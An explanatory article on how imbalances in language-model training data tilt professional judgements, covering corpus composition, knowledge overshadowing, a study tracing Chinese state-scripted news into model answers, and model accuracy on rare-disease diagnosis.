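# How imbalances in training data shape language models' professional judgements

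## How training text becomes a judgement, and when a tilt counts as bias

Training-data bias is a systematic tilt in a language model's outputs that comes from what its training data contain, omit or over-represent, and that is wrong by some stated standard. The best-known examples concern people's sex, race or age, but the bias can also affect professional judgements, such as which of two diseases a model names first, which country's law it applies to a contract, which shares it recommends, which papers it cites or which software library it installs. Some diseases, countries, companies and papers appear far more often than others in a model's training corpus, the enormous body of text it learns from. This imbalance does not necessarily carry over into the model's advice, and the advice may still be right when it does.

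### Predicting the next word

*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" lower probabilities. To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model answers questions in the same way. Its training text contains many questions followed by their answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question.

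The probabilities come from training. At each position in the corpus, the training program looks at the word that really comes next and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, from the probability that the model gave to that word. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* averages the loss over a stretch of T words:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

The loss is zero if the model gave the true next word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, to lower the average loss.

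Suppose one opening occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed by A 95 times and by B five times. If the model gives A the probability p and B the probability 1 − p, its average loss is −0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.95, so the best prediction matches the proportions in the text. The loss does not depend on whether A or B is true, or on how common they are outside the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats this first training as density estimation, the fitting of a probability distribution to data, and argues that the fitting produces certain errors even when the training text contains none.

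The way a program chooses words from the model's scores can enlarge a majority. Most programs divide the scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two words, so a lead of 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1. In the textbook's four-word example, the top word's probability rises from about 0.45 to 0.59 when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, and to 0.95 when it falls to 0.1. A program that always picks the most probable word will give an answer with a 55% probability every time.

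Real questions seldom repeat the corpus word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar passages, and raw counts are only a rough guide to its answers. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) checked this on OLMo 2, a model family with a public corpus. They gave the models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the year at which the predicted verb changed from the past tense to the present or future. The models' output closely followed counts of the same phrases in the training text: in both, the change came at 2022 or earlier after the first stage of training and at 2023 or later after the second. When asked directly for the current year, however, the same models gave answers averaging between 2011 and 2016. Those averages matched neither the last year the text covered, 2023, nor the year it named most often,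 which was 2008 in one stage and 2010 in the other.

### What later training and supplied documents change

After training a model on its corpus, developers train it further in post-training, first on examples of requests with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and finally on problems with checkable answers. Post-training can override what the model learned from the corpus. After the first of these steps, OLMo 2 answered 2023 to all ten of van Adrichem's ways of asking for the year, and the probability of its answer rose from around 5% to between 50% and 60%.

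Post-training data are also imbalanced, though. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 public post-training datasets for 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms. The American form made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences, and 81% in the datasets used to teach preferences and safety. All six pretraining corpora they examined also favoured American forms. Spelling does little harm, but the people who write and rate responses bring other habits too. San Martín (2025), in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, notes that such ratings often rest on North American norms and can push a model further towards a US-centred view. A tilt in a finished chatbot is therefore not, by itself, evidence about its pretraining corpus.

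A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Many products also supply documents. A search tool finds relevant pages, the program places them before the question, and the model predicts its answer from all of this text. A good document can fill a gap in parametric knowledge, but what the weights already hold can still affect the answer. The OLMo researchers showed this with an instruction instead of a document. When they put a different current year in the prompt, the models stated the new year in 94.6% of trials, but the year at which their verbs changed tense moved to match in only 1.7%.

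### What the corpora contain

The makers of the leading commercial models do not disclose their training data in detail, so most figures come from open corpora and from Common Crawl, a non-profit's web archive that most developers use. Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Its most frequent sites include Blogspot, Wikipedia, WordPress and eBay. It excludes pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media and any subscription database of case law or medical journals.

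*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets the archive's languages beside their shares of the world's speakers:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

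English has about 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. German and Japanese have even more per speaker than English, so the imbalance doesn't favour only English. Developers have often tilted the mix further towards English. Nayeem and Rafiei put English at about 93% of the training data for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, two older models. As an extreme example, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a corpus covering 101 languages, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese.

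Country is harder to measure, because .com addresses aren't tied to one, and neither a web address nor a server's location shows where the writer lives. In Common Crawl's own statistics for 2026, .com and .net account for 45% of pages. European addresses make up 29.7%, Asian 8.9%, South American 3.0% and African 0.6%. San Martín cites figures based on server location for C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. By that measure, 51.3% of the content was in the United States, and India came second with 3.4%.

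*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics. Entertainment took 8.1%, finance and business 7.5%, health 6.5%, science and technology 4.1%, and crime and law 3.1%. A widely used filter that keeps pages of high educational value raised science to 15.8% and health to 14.3%, and cut finance to 3.7% and law to 2.2%. Two developers who start from the same crawl can therefore train on quite different mixes of topics. Scholarly text is a small part of some corpora even before filtering. Dolma, the open corpus behind OLMo, has 89 billion tokens from the discussion site Reddit and 70 billion from Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, according to *Facts Fade Fast* (2025).

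Training text is also spread unevenly over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that text from different periods in a single corpus can differ as much as text from two separate corpora, partly because the crawler's coverage changes. This is a problem for professionals when a rule has changed recently, because the old version may have been quoted for ten years and the new one for only a few months.

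### Three routes from text to tilt

The simplest way training data can skew a judgement is by containing little or nothing on a subject. The model still produces an answer, using whatever related material it has. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites tests in which models made more errors about poorer countries, and recalled events in the United States better than events in Brazil or France. It links these gaps to an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%. The link is likely but unproven, because the tests did not vary the training data.

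Information can also be present but displaced by more frequent material. When an often-stated fact displaces a seldom-stated one, researchers call the effect knowledge overshadowing. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in wrong answers about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. About 40% to 70% of the errors made by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, named something more popular than the right answer, with popularity measured by links from Wikipedia's language editions. The low end of that range is weak evidence, since a blind guess might be more popular than the right answer about half the time. For films, the typical wrong director was more obscure than the right one. The basketball results are much stronger evidence. The model was least accurate on these questions, its wrong answers came from a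 small set of cities, and the median wrong city had a popularity score of 186, against 75 for the right one. Ni and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not tell whether more common facts had displaced the right one or the model had never learned it.

They also found that models tended to give a wrong answer about a film or song a higher probability the more often it appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether its answer is right, because appearing together often raises both the chance of error and the model's confidence.

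The remaining way training text can shape a judgement is through names. A model learns what a word means largely from the words around it, an idea Jurafsky and Martin trace to the distributional hypothesis of the 1950s. If the name of a university or publisher often appears near praise and correct answers, the model can come to rate anything carrying that name more highly. This is called source preference. Giving the model the document does not remove the preference, because the name comes with the document, but hiding the name might. When the problem is missing information, the model needs more text instead.

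### A prior is not yet a bias

A model that leans towards the common answer before it has seen the details of a case is doing what any competent doctor does. This lean, called a prior, is sound if it matches the base rate, meaning how common each answer is in the relevant population. It becomes a problem when it reflects how often an answer appears in text rather than how often it occurs in that population.

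Take two diagnoses. A is twice as common as B among the patients of a clinic, but texts mention A 20 times as often. A patient's findings favour B by 5 to 1, that is, they are five times as likely in someone with B as in someone with A. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

- With the patients as the prior, the odds for B are 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.
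- With the texts as the prior, they are 1/20 × 5 = 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

A doctor who ignored priors would get 5 to 1, or 83%, which is also wrong. The model's error comes from taking its prior from text. When asked for a single diagnosis, a model with this prior names A for every patient with these findings and is wrong about 71% of them, whereas naming B would be wrong for 29%.

The textual prior divides the odds for B by ten whatever the findings are, but the error matters most when the findings are ambiguous. If a laboratory test favoured B by 1,000 to 1, the correct probability of B would be 99.8% and the distorted one 98%, and the treatment would be the same. An examination made up of textbook cases with decisive findings could therefore miss the problem entirely. This calculation assumes that a model uses text frequency in this way, and experiments are needed to establish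 whether any model does.

### Four standards for calling a tilt wrong

In clinical work, the base rate determines whether a tilt counts as bias. Other fields need a different standard for a sound judgement, and researchers have used four.

The most direct check on a judgement is the later outcome, such as the biopsy result, the court's decision or the share price a year on. Outcomes take time to arrive, and checking against them requires many cases, since even the correct 71% judgement fails for 29 patients in a hundred. Some choices, such as which of two adequate software libraries to install, may have no clear outcome.

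Another standard is the rule that applies locally. If the law where a client lives allows three years to bring a claim and the model gives another country's limit of six years, the model is wrong, however often the six-year rule appears in print. This check is quick, but it does not help where the rules leave room for judgement.

Researchers can test whether irrelevant labels affect a model's judgement without knowing the right answer. In a label swap, they keep the content fixed, change the name attached to it and see whether the verdict changes. If the same report earns a 9 under one publisher's name and a 6 under another's, the name has affected the score. But a publisher's name can be relevant. A publisher with strict fact-checking has earned some trust, and a reader who cannot check a claim is right to take that into account. The test also misses errors that a model makes in the same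 way under every name.

Where none of this is available, researchers compare the model's choices with those of experts. This comparison is only as reliable as the experts, who have read much of the same literature that went into the corpus and may have picked up the same tilt from it.

The standards can disagree about a single answer. A hospital's guideline may still prescribe an older drug after trials have favoured a newer one, so a model that follows the guideline fails on outcomes. A model that gives weight to a journal's name may predict better which findings will hold up, but that weight also makes it fail the label swap. Removing the journal's name would then remove the tilt but make the predictions worse.

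## State-scripted news in China: a tilt followed from the corpus to the answer

The fairness of a country's local elections does not depend on the language of the question, so if a model judges them more favourably in one language than in another, the language has affected its judgement, much as a publisher's name can in a label swap. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in commercial models' answers about China, and they argue that it comes partly from news that the Chinese government writes or selects. The six studies in their *Nature* paper range from an analysis of training text to a test of models' answers about 37 other countries.

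China suits this research because some of its government's influence on the news can be traced. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as news. In earlier work, members of the team identified 530,694 such articles from 2012 to 2022. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through approved material. The paper calls the two collections state-coordinated media.

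### State-written text in an open corpus

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that draws on Common Crawl and has 189 million Chinese-language documents. They scored each document from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences it shared with a state-coordinated article, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants then read a sample of pairs. Among pairs just above the cut-off, one saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

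About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while pages about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate. When the researchers ran the same search using a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles instead, only 0.13% of the corpus matched.

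Only 12.2% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, and the ten most common sources included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most pages shared passages with a state-coordinated article instead of reprinting all of it. A developer who trains on such a crawl will therefore include official phrasing in the training data, often with nothing to mark its origin. The search could not show which developers had done so, or whether the text had changed any model's answers.

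### Phrases that commercial models can complete

The team then studied commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) noted that outsiders cannot tell how much of such models' Chinese training text comes from state-controlled outlets. But outsiders can look for traces of it, because a model sometimes reproduces passages that appeared often in its training text.

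Waight and colleagues selected about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the ending as memorised if it was a near-copy of the original. The models reproduced the endings of between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. These figures are a poor estimate of how much state text the models have memorised overall, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to remember.

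Stock phrases might also be easy to guess. To check, the researchers looked up the openings in a sample of about 9.5 million web pages. Of the ordinary openings, 44% had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state openings, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

A further test used randomly chosen three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles, each printed by at least 30 newspapers on the same day. The five models produced 50 near-copies, covering 37 different passages. Some of these are weaker evidence because the passages are formulaic. For example, four models completed a report of Xi's condolences to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire in Moscow, but a model trained on several such messages could produce much of another. Together, the completions make it likely that the models had trained on official Chinese text, but they do not show how much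 of it the models had trained on or which websites it came from.

### Training a model on the scripts

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained a model on it. They used Llama 2 13B, whose weights anyone can download and whose original corpus contained very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. Separate copies received one of three kinds of text:

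- news that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- general Chinese web pages of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated articles.

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They gave all the versions the same post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions with responses, then asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from a Llama that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each model's answer about half the time.

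After retraining on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web pages both said it is, while the model trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country".

The effect was strongest for questions about China asked in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. The team repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same general pattern.

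This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data, and it shows that scripted news can tilt a model's answers. The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative, because both sets came from state-controlled newspapers in the same country and language. But the sets were matched on topics as broad as business and finance, so differences in subject may explain part of the gap.

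The effect may be a different size in commercial models. Llama was trained on little other Chinese text, and the scripts came last in its training, when text tends to have a stronger effect. The paper's error bars also cover only variation among the questions, not variation between repeated training runs.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model trained on official news should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered study. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to 70 questions about China, one prompted in Chinese and the other in English. The answers were translated into the same language so that the assistants did not know which was which. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer that was originally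 in Chinese. For 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

The researchers then put 828 questions about six countries to four models, with a language model as the judge. For questions about China, the judge preferred the answer from the Chinese prompt at these rates:

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 |
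| Claude Opus | 88.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |

The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Using human ratings to correct for the judge's errors barely changed the estimates.

Questions from real users gave the same result. The team took 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half the users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, while about 30% wanted information or an opinion. A tilt can therefore reach people who never asked for the model's opinion of China.

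The researchers controlled the language of each question, so these audits establish that language changes the answers. They leave open why it does.

### Thirty-seven countries

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, including Vietnam, Türkiye, Poland and Denmark. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the press freedom index of the advocacy group Reporters Without Borders.

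The less free a country's press was, the more likely models were to portray the country more favourably in its own language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the national language. The differences between languages were much smaller for questions about individual leaders than for questions about countries and institutions.

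The team repeated part of the study with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English, to check whether the pattern arose because English-language writing is harder on some governments than on others. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese. It mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the home country, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China.

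This result is a correlation. Countries with less press freedom also tend to differ in wealth, political history and the amount of text they put online, and the researchers could not vary any of these.

### Why the studies are stronger together

No one outside the AI companies has compared a commercial model with a copy trained without state-written text. Outsiders cannot inspect the companies' training data, and training many large models from scratch would cost too much. Waight and colleagues instead argue that state media control is the best single explanation for all six results.

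Each result could be explained without state media shaping the model's answers, but each would need a different explanation. A model might complete an official phrase because it is formulaic, but that would not explain why its answers are more favourable in Chinese. OpenAI might have made GPT-4o more critical in English during post-training, but that would not explain why copies of Llama with identical post-training differed. The argument also doesn't depend on every study being right. Without the memorisation tests, for example, there would still be state text in an open corpus, an experiment showing its effect and a matching gap in commercial models.

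The combined evidence makes some influence from state media likely. It does not measure that influence, so nobody can say how much of GPT-4o's 84% would remain if its corpus had contained no scripted news.

### Other explanations for the gap

Post-training is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for commercial models, because companies keep that stage private too. In the Llama experiment, the effect of scripted news shrank when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, so some of the commercial gap may exist because developers do more post-training in English. The country comparison makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gap. Developers probably do little post-training in Estonian or Icelandic, yet the models did not generally favour countries with a free press when answering in those countries' languages.

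A developer's choices may matter more than state-scripted text that happens to be in the training data. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference comes from post-training and how much from the two companies' different corpora.

Users of different languages may also word their questions differently, and a model's answers may reflect that wording. The audits largely avoid this by translating the same question, though a word such as "autocrat" may not be equally strong in both languages. A model could still infer from the language that the reader is Chinese and favour China in its answer. If models did this for every country, Danish answers should favour Denmark as Vietnamese answers favour Vietnam, but the study of 37 countries found no such general effect.

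State influence is hard to separate from real differences of opinion. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model may simply reflect their views. This seems to be part of the explanation, since general Chinese web pages also made Llama's answers more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect, so ordinary opinion is unlikely to account for everything.

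Web text is a poor record of opinion because censors remove criticism before a crawler can collect it. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* cites earlier work that compared Baidu Baike, a heavily censored Chinese encyclopedia, with Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in China. A free press can tilt text toward criticism. Waight and colleagues point to research suggesting that competition between news outlets encourages negative stories, which could explain why some models were harsher about free countries in those countries' languages.

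### Criticism, and the evidence on Russia

In flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs*, a post on a personal blog, the writer objects that the paper's criteria apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. This is a fair objection to the audits, which show that two answers differ but not which is closer to the truth, and the English answer may be tilted too. Waight and colleagues accept the wider point, since they expect any institution with enough text, including companies and religious denominations, to have this kind of influence. The objection does not affect the finding that scripted news moved Llama further than unscripted news did.

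Research on Russia is more reassuring. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier audits suggested. When the chatbots do present the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. They attribute the earlier alarm mainly to audits that put too few questions to too few models. Their result is compatible with the findings on China, because a model can describe a government more favourably in one language without repeating specific false claims.

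Results also depend on which questions are asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from a group that studies disinformation, looked at topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Those claims came from web searches, so the brief is not evidence about training data, but it shows that search can introduce state narratives into a model's answers as well as correct them.

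### Using a model to summarise a country's politics

A journalist might ask a model about Vietnam in Vietnamese to draw on local sources, and get an account closer to the government's. Asking in English as well will reveal some differences, but agreement between the two answers doesn't prove that either is sound. The user also needs to see the sources. A reader who recognises a state newspaper can discount what it prints, but a model's summary may repeat the newspaper's wording without naming it. The language of a question may also affect other professional judgements, such as which country's law a model assumes or how it rates a Chinese company, but those effects need to be tested separately.

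This can happen without a developer favouring any government. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a great deal of text, repeats key ideas in consistent wording and dominates a language that is scarce in the corpus. State media often meet these conditions, and they tend to leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that state media supply up to 17.8% of all web data in some less common languages, with the highest share in Uyghur.

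Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but governments now have a reason to seek it. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data, and warned that such data could shape the worldview models convey.

Developers could exclude official websites from their training text, but this would miss the many passages of state media copied onto other sites. To catch those, a filter would have to match the wording, which would also remove independent reports that quote it.

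## Rare diseases: often-mentioned conditions displace seldom-mentioned ones

Medical writing unintentionally covers some diseases more than others. Common diseases have more patients and more trials, and a few rare ones appear often in textbooks. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that there are more than 7,000 rare diseases and that between 3.5% and 5.9% of people have one. If a model's diagnoses depend partly on how often each disease appears in its training data, people with rare diseases are the most likely to get a wrong answer.

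The suspected mechanism is knowledge overshadowing. Researchers have studied it mostly with invented facts, so they can control how often a model sees each one.

### Training models on unequal facts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, further trained five open models on sets of competing facts that shared much of their wording but had different answers. The popular facts appeared 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as often as the others. One task was about when an invented event would happen, and another was about where an event took place. The researchers then asked about the less popular facts and counted how often the models gave the popular answer.

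They divided this error rate by the share of popular questions the model answered correctly, to allow for imperfect learning. For example, a model that gives the popular answer to 90% of the popular questions and to 45% of the others has a relative error rate of 50%. In a separate test, they replaced the sentences with random sequences of tokens. The table gives the relative error rates for two of the models.

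| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, dates | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, places | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Pythia 410M, dates | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Pythia 410M, places | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Pythia 410M, random tokens | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |

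The models made these errors even though the training data contained the right answers. Errors were especially common when the less popular question differed by the word "not", such as who is not a renowned physicist. Llama-2's error rate on those questions was already 72.7% at a ratio of 10:1. Clinical notes contain many such negatives because doctors record the symptoms a patient doesn't have. However, the experiment included no medical text.

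### A law for the error rate

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the team trained models from scratch on random token sequences and fitted a formula to their errors:

R = α · log(P / P₀)

R is the relative error rate, P is the ratio of popular to less popular examples, and α and P₀ are constants estimated from the data. Each doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points to R. Two more formulas of the same form describe the effects of length and model size.

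Length here means the length of the whole prompt divided by that of the part that distinguishes the less popular fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the researchers count "singer" as one token out of seven, so the value is 7. The more text surrounds the distinguishing word, the more easily a model overlooks it. In the paper's example, GPT-4o received a short question in which the cat in Schrödinger's box was dead to begin with, and it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When a longer question also described the other contents of the box, it answered 50%. If the same law held in medicine, the patients most at risk would be those with one telling symptom in a long history.

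The researchers used the formulas to predict the errors of other models that they had further trained on sentences in ordinary language. The predictions missed the actual rate by 8.0% of its value on average, so for an actual rate of 50%, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%. The law must fail at the top of the scale, since error rates cannot exceed 100%. The 2024 results also depart from it in places. For Llama-2's dates, for example, going from 25:1 to 50:1 added 8.4 points, while going from 50:1 to 100:1 added 11.7.

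Surprisingly, larger models made more of these errors. The team suggests that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so merge a less popular fact into a similar popular one. In the 2024 test with random tokens, however, the effect was slight within the Pythia model family. The average error rate was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for the largest, which is about 17 times its size.

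### Displaced, or never learned?

A model that gives the popular answer may never have learned the less common fact, or may have stored it but ranked the popular answer higher. The 2025 paper has evidence of the latter. The researchers removed words from a question to see which answers the model would favour without them, then lowered the scores of those answers. This raised Llama-2's correct answers on the date questions from 41.4% to 65.0% without further training, so the model must have stored many of the facts it had been getting wrong.

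Outside such controlled training, the evidence is less direct. Ni and colleagues also found that in 20% to 40% of GPT-3.5's errors about films, songs and basketball players, the wrong answer appeared alongside the question's subject in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer as its director. The medical equivalent would be naming the disease that articles most often mention alongside a symptom, even when the patient's other symptoms rule it out.

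### Diagnosis as diseases become rarer

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu et al., 2026) measured how models' diagnoses change with the rarity of the disease, using Phenopacket Store, a collection of 10,374 published patient cases. Each case lists a confirmed genetic diagnosis and the patient's findings in standard terms, such as seizures or short stature. The models received only the findings and had to name five diseases in order of likelihood.

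The researchers took the prevalence of each disease from Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000, and less-rare if it is more common. They analysed diseases of unknown prevalence separately.

The researchers used a sample of 2,000 patients to test eight small open models that a hospital could run itself, five medical models, and three configurations of the much larger DeepSeek-V4. For comparison, they built a retrieval program that matches a patient's findings against curated profiles of 8,553 genetic diseases and gives unusual findings more weight. They also ran Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use, without the genetic data it normally receives. The table shows how often some of these systems ranked the correct diagnosis first (for Exomiser, the correct gene).

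| System | Less-rare diseases (%) | Ultra-rare diseases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6 | 4.3 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5 | 22.4 |
| Retrieval program | 31.4 | 25.6 |
| Exomiser | 21.2 | 13.3 |

Most of the small models nearly matched DeepSeek on less-rare diseases, but none exceeded 4.6% accuracy on ultra-rare ones. When diseases are split into finer bands, accuracy falls steadily as they become rarer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right for 45.8% of patients with diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% at 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% below one in a million. The retrieval program's accuracy fell only from 34.0% to 25.2% across the same bands.

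Larger models did better on ultra-rare diseases, although the overshadowing law might suggest the opposite. The law covers errors on facts that every model in the experiment had seen, but a larger model may also have learned about diseases that a smaller one had not. The benefit of reasoning is smaller than it appears, because DeepSeek returned no usable answer for some of the harder patients when reasoning was on. Among patients with answers both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 points.

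A doctor cannot solve the problem by accepting only a small model's most confident answers. At 4.6% accuracy, the model correctly diagnoses about five of every 100 patients, so even if the doctor could pick the ten best answers, about five would be wrong.

### Counting patients or counting diseases

These percentages weight every patient equally, so diseases with more patients affect them more. The less-rare group has 1,167 patients but only 81 diseases, and 405 of the patients have neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known condition that the models often recognise. The ultra-rare group has 291 diseases, and none accounts for more than 9.7% of its patients.

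When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight instead, the small models' accuracy on the less-rare group fell from about 40% to about 10%. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases hardly changed and remained poor, at 1.3% to 4.9%. The models had been 9 to 25 times as accurate on the less-rare group as on ultra-rare diseases, but with equal weighting they were only 2 to 6 times as accurate. Much of the original gap therefore came from a few famous diseases.

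The retrieval program's advantage is less certain. One curator account created 98.7% of the patient records and also contributed many of the findings in the disease profiles, sometimes from the same articles. The researchers therefore deleted from a profile any finding whose only source was the patient's own article, which cut the program's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases from 49.4% to 25.6%. When they deleted every finding that the article supported, even if other articles did too, accuracy fell to 5.2%, well below DeepSeek's and not clearly different from that of the best small models. The program scored 23.0% overall on three outside collections, with results ranging from 0% to 53.8%. The language models may also have had an unfair advantage, since their training text probably included some of the same case reports.

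### Real hospital notes

Published cases tend to be tidy, because their writers already know the diagnosis and choose which findings to report. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built a test from the notes of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. A language model searched the notes for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results, at least three of whom had to agree. This left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses between them and an average of 128 findings each, many times more than in earlier collections.

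Five open models received the findings, and each named ten rare diseases. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, put the correct disease first for 20.3% of the diagnoses and included it somewhere in its list for 40.1%. The figures for OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, were 9.5% and 26.3%. In Jiang's test, too, a smaller OpenBioLLM did slightly worse on ultra-rare diseases than a Llama model of the same size. General medical training does not necessarily help with rare diseases, perhaps because medical text also mentions some diseases more often than others.

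The models did better when a patient's findings closely matched the disease's published description. Almost all patients had at least one finding from that description, but one match is weak evidence when a patient has 128 findings, many of which may come from other illnesses. The study shows that models struggle with real notes, but it did not compare diseases by prevalence, so it does not show that the cause is how often a disease is mentioned in text.

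### Few patients and few pages

Rare diseases usually have little written about them because there are few patients to study. A model may miss a rare disease because its training data contains little about it, because it treats the disease as unlikely, as a doctor would, or because the disease resembles many others. Lower accuracy on rarer diseases could have any of these causes. Accuracy scores also do not record which disease a model named instead, so they cannot show directly that a better-known disease displaced the correct one.

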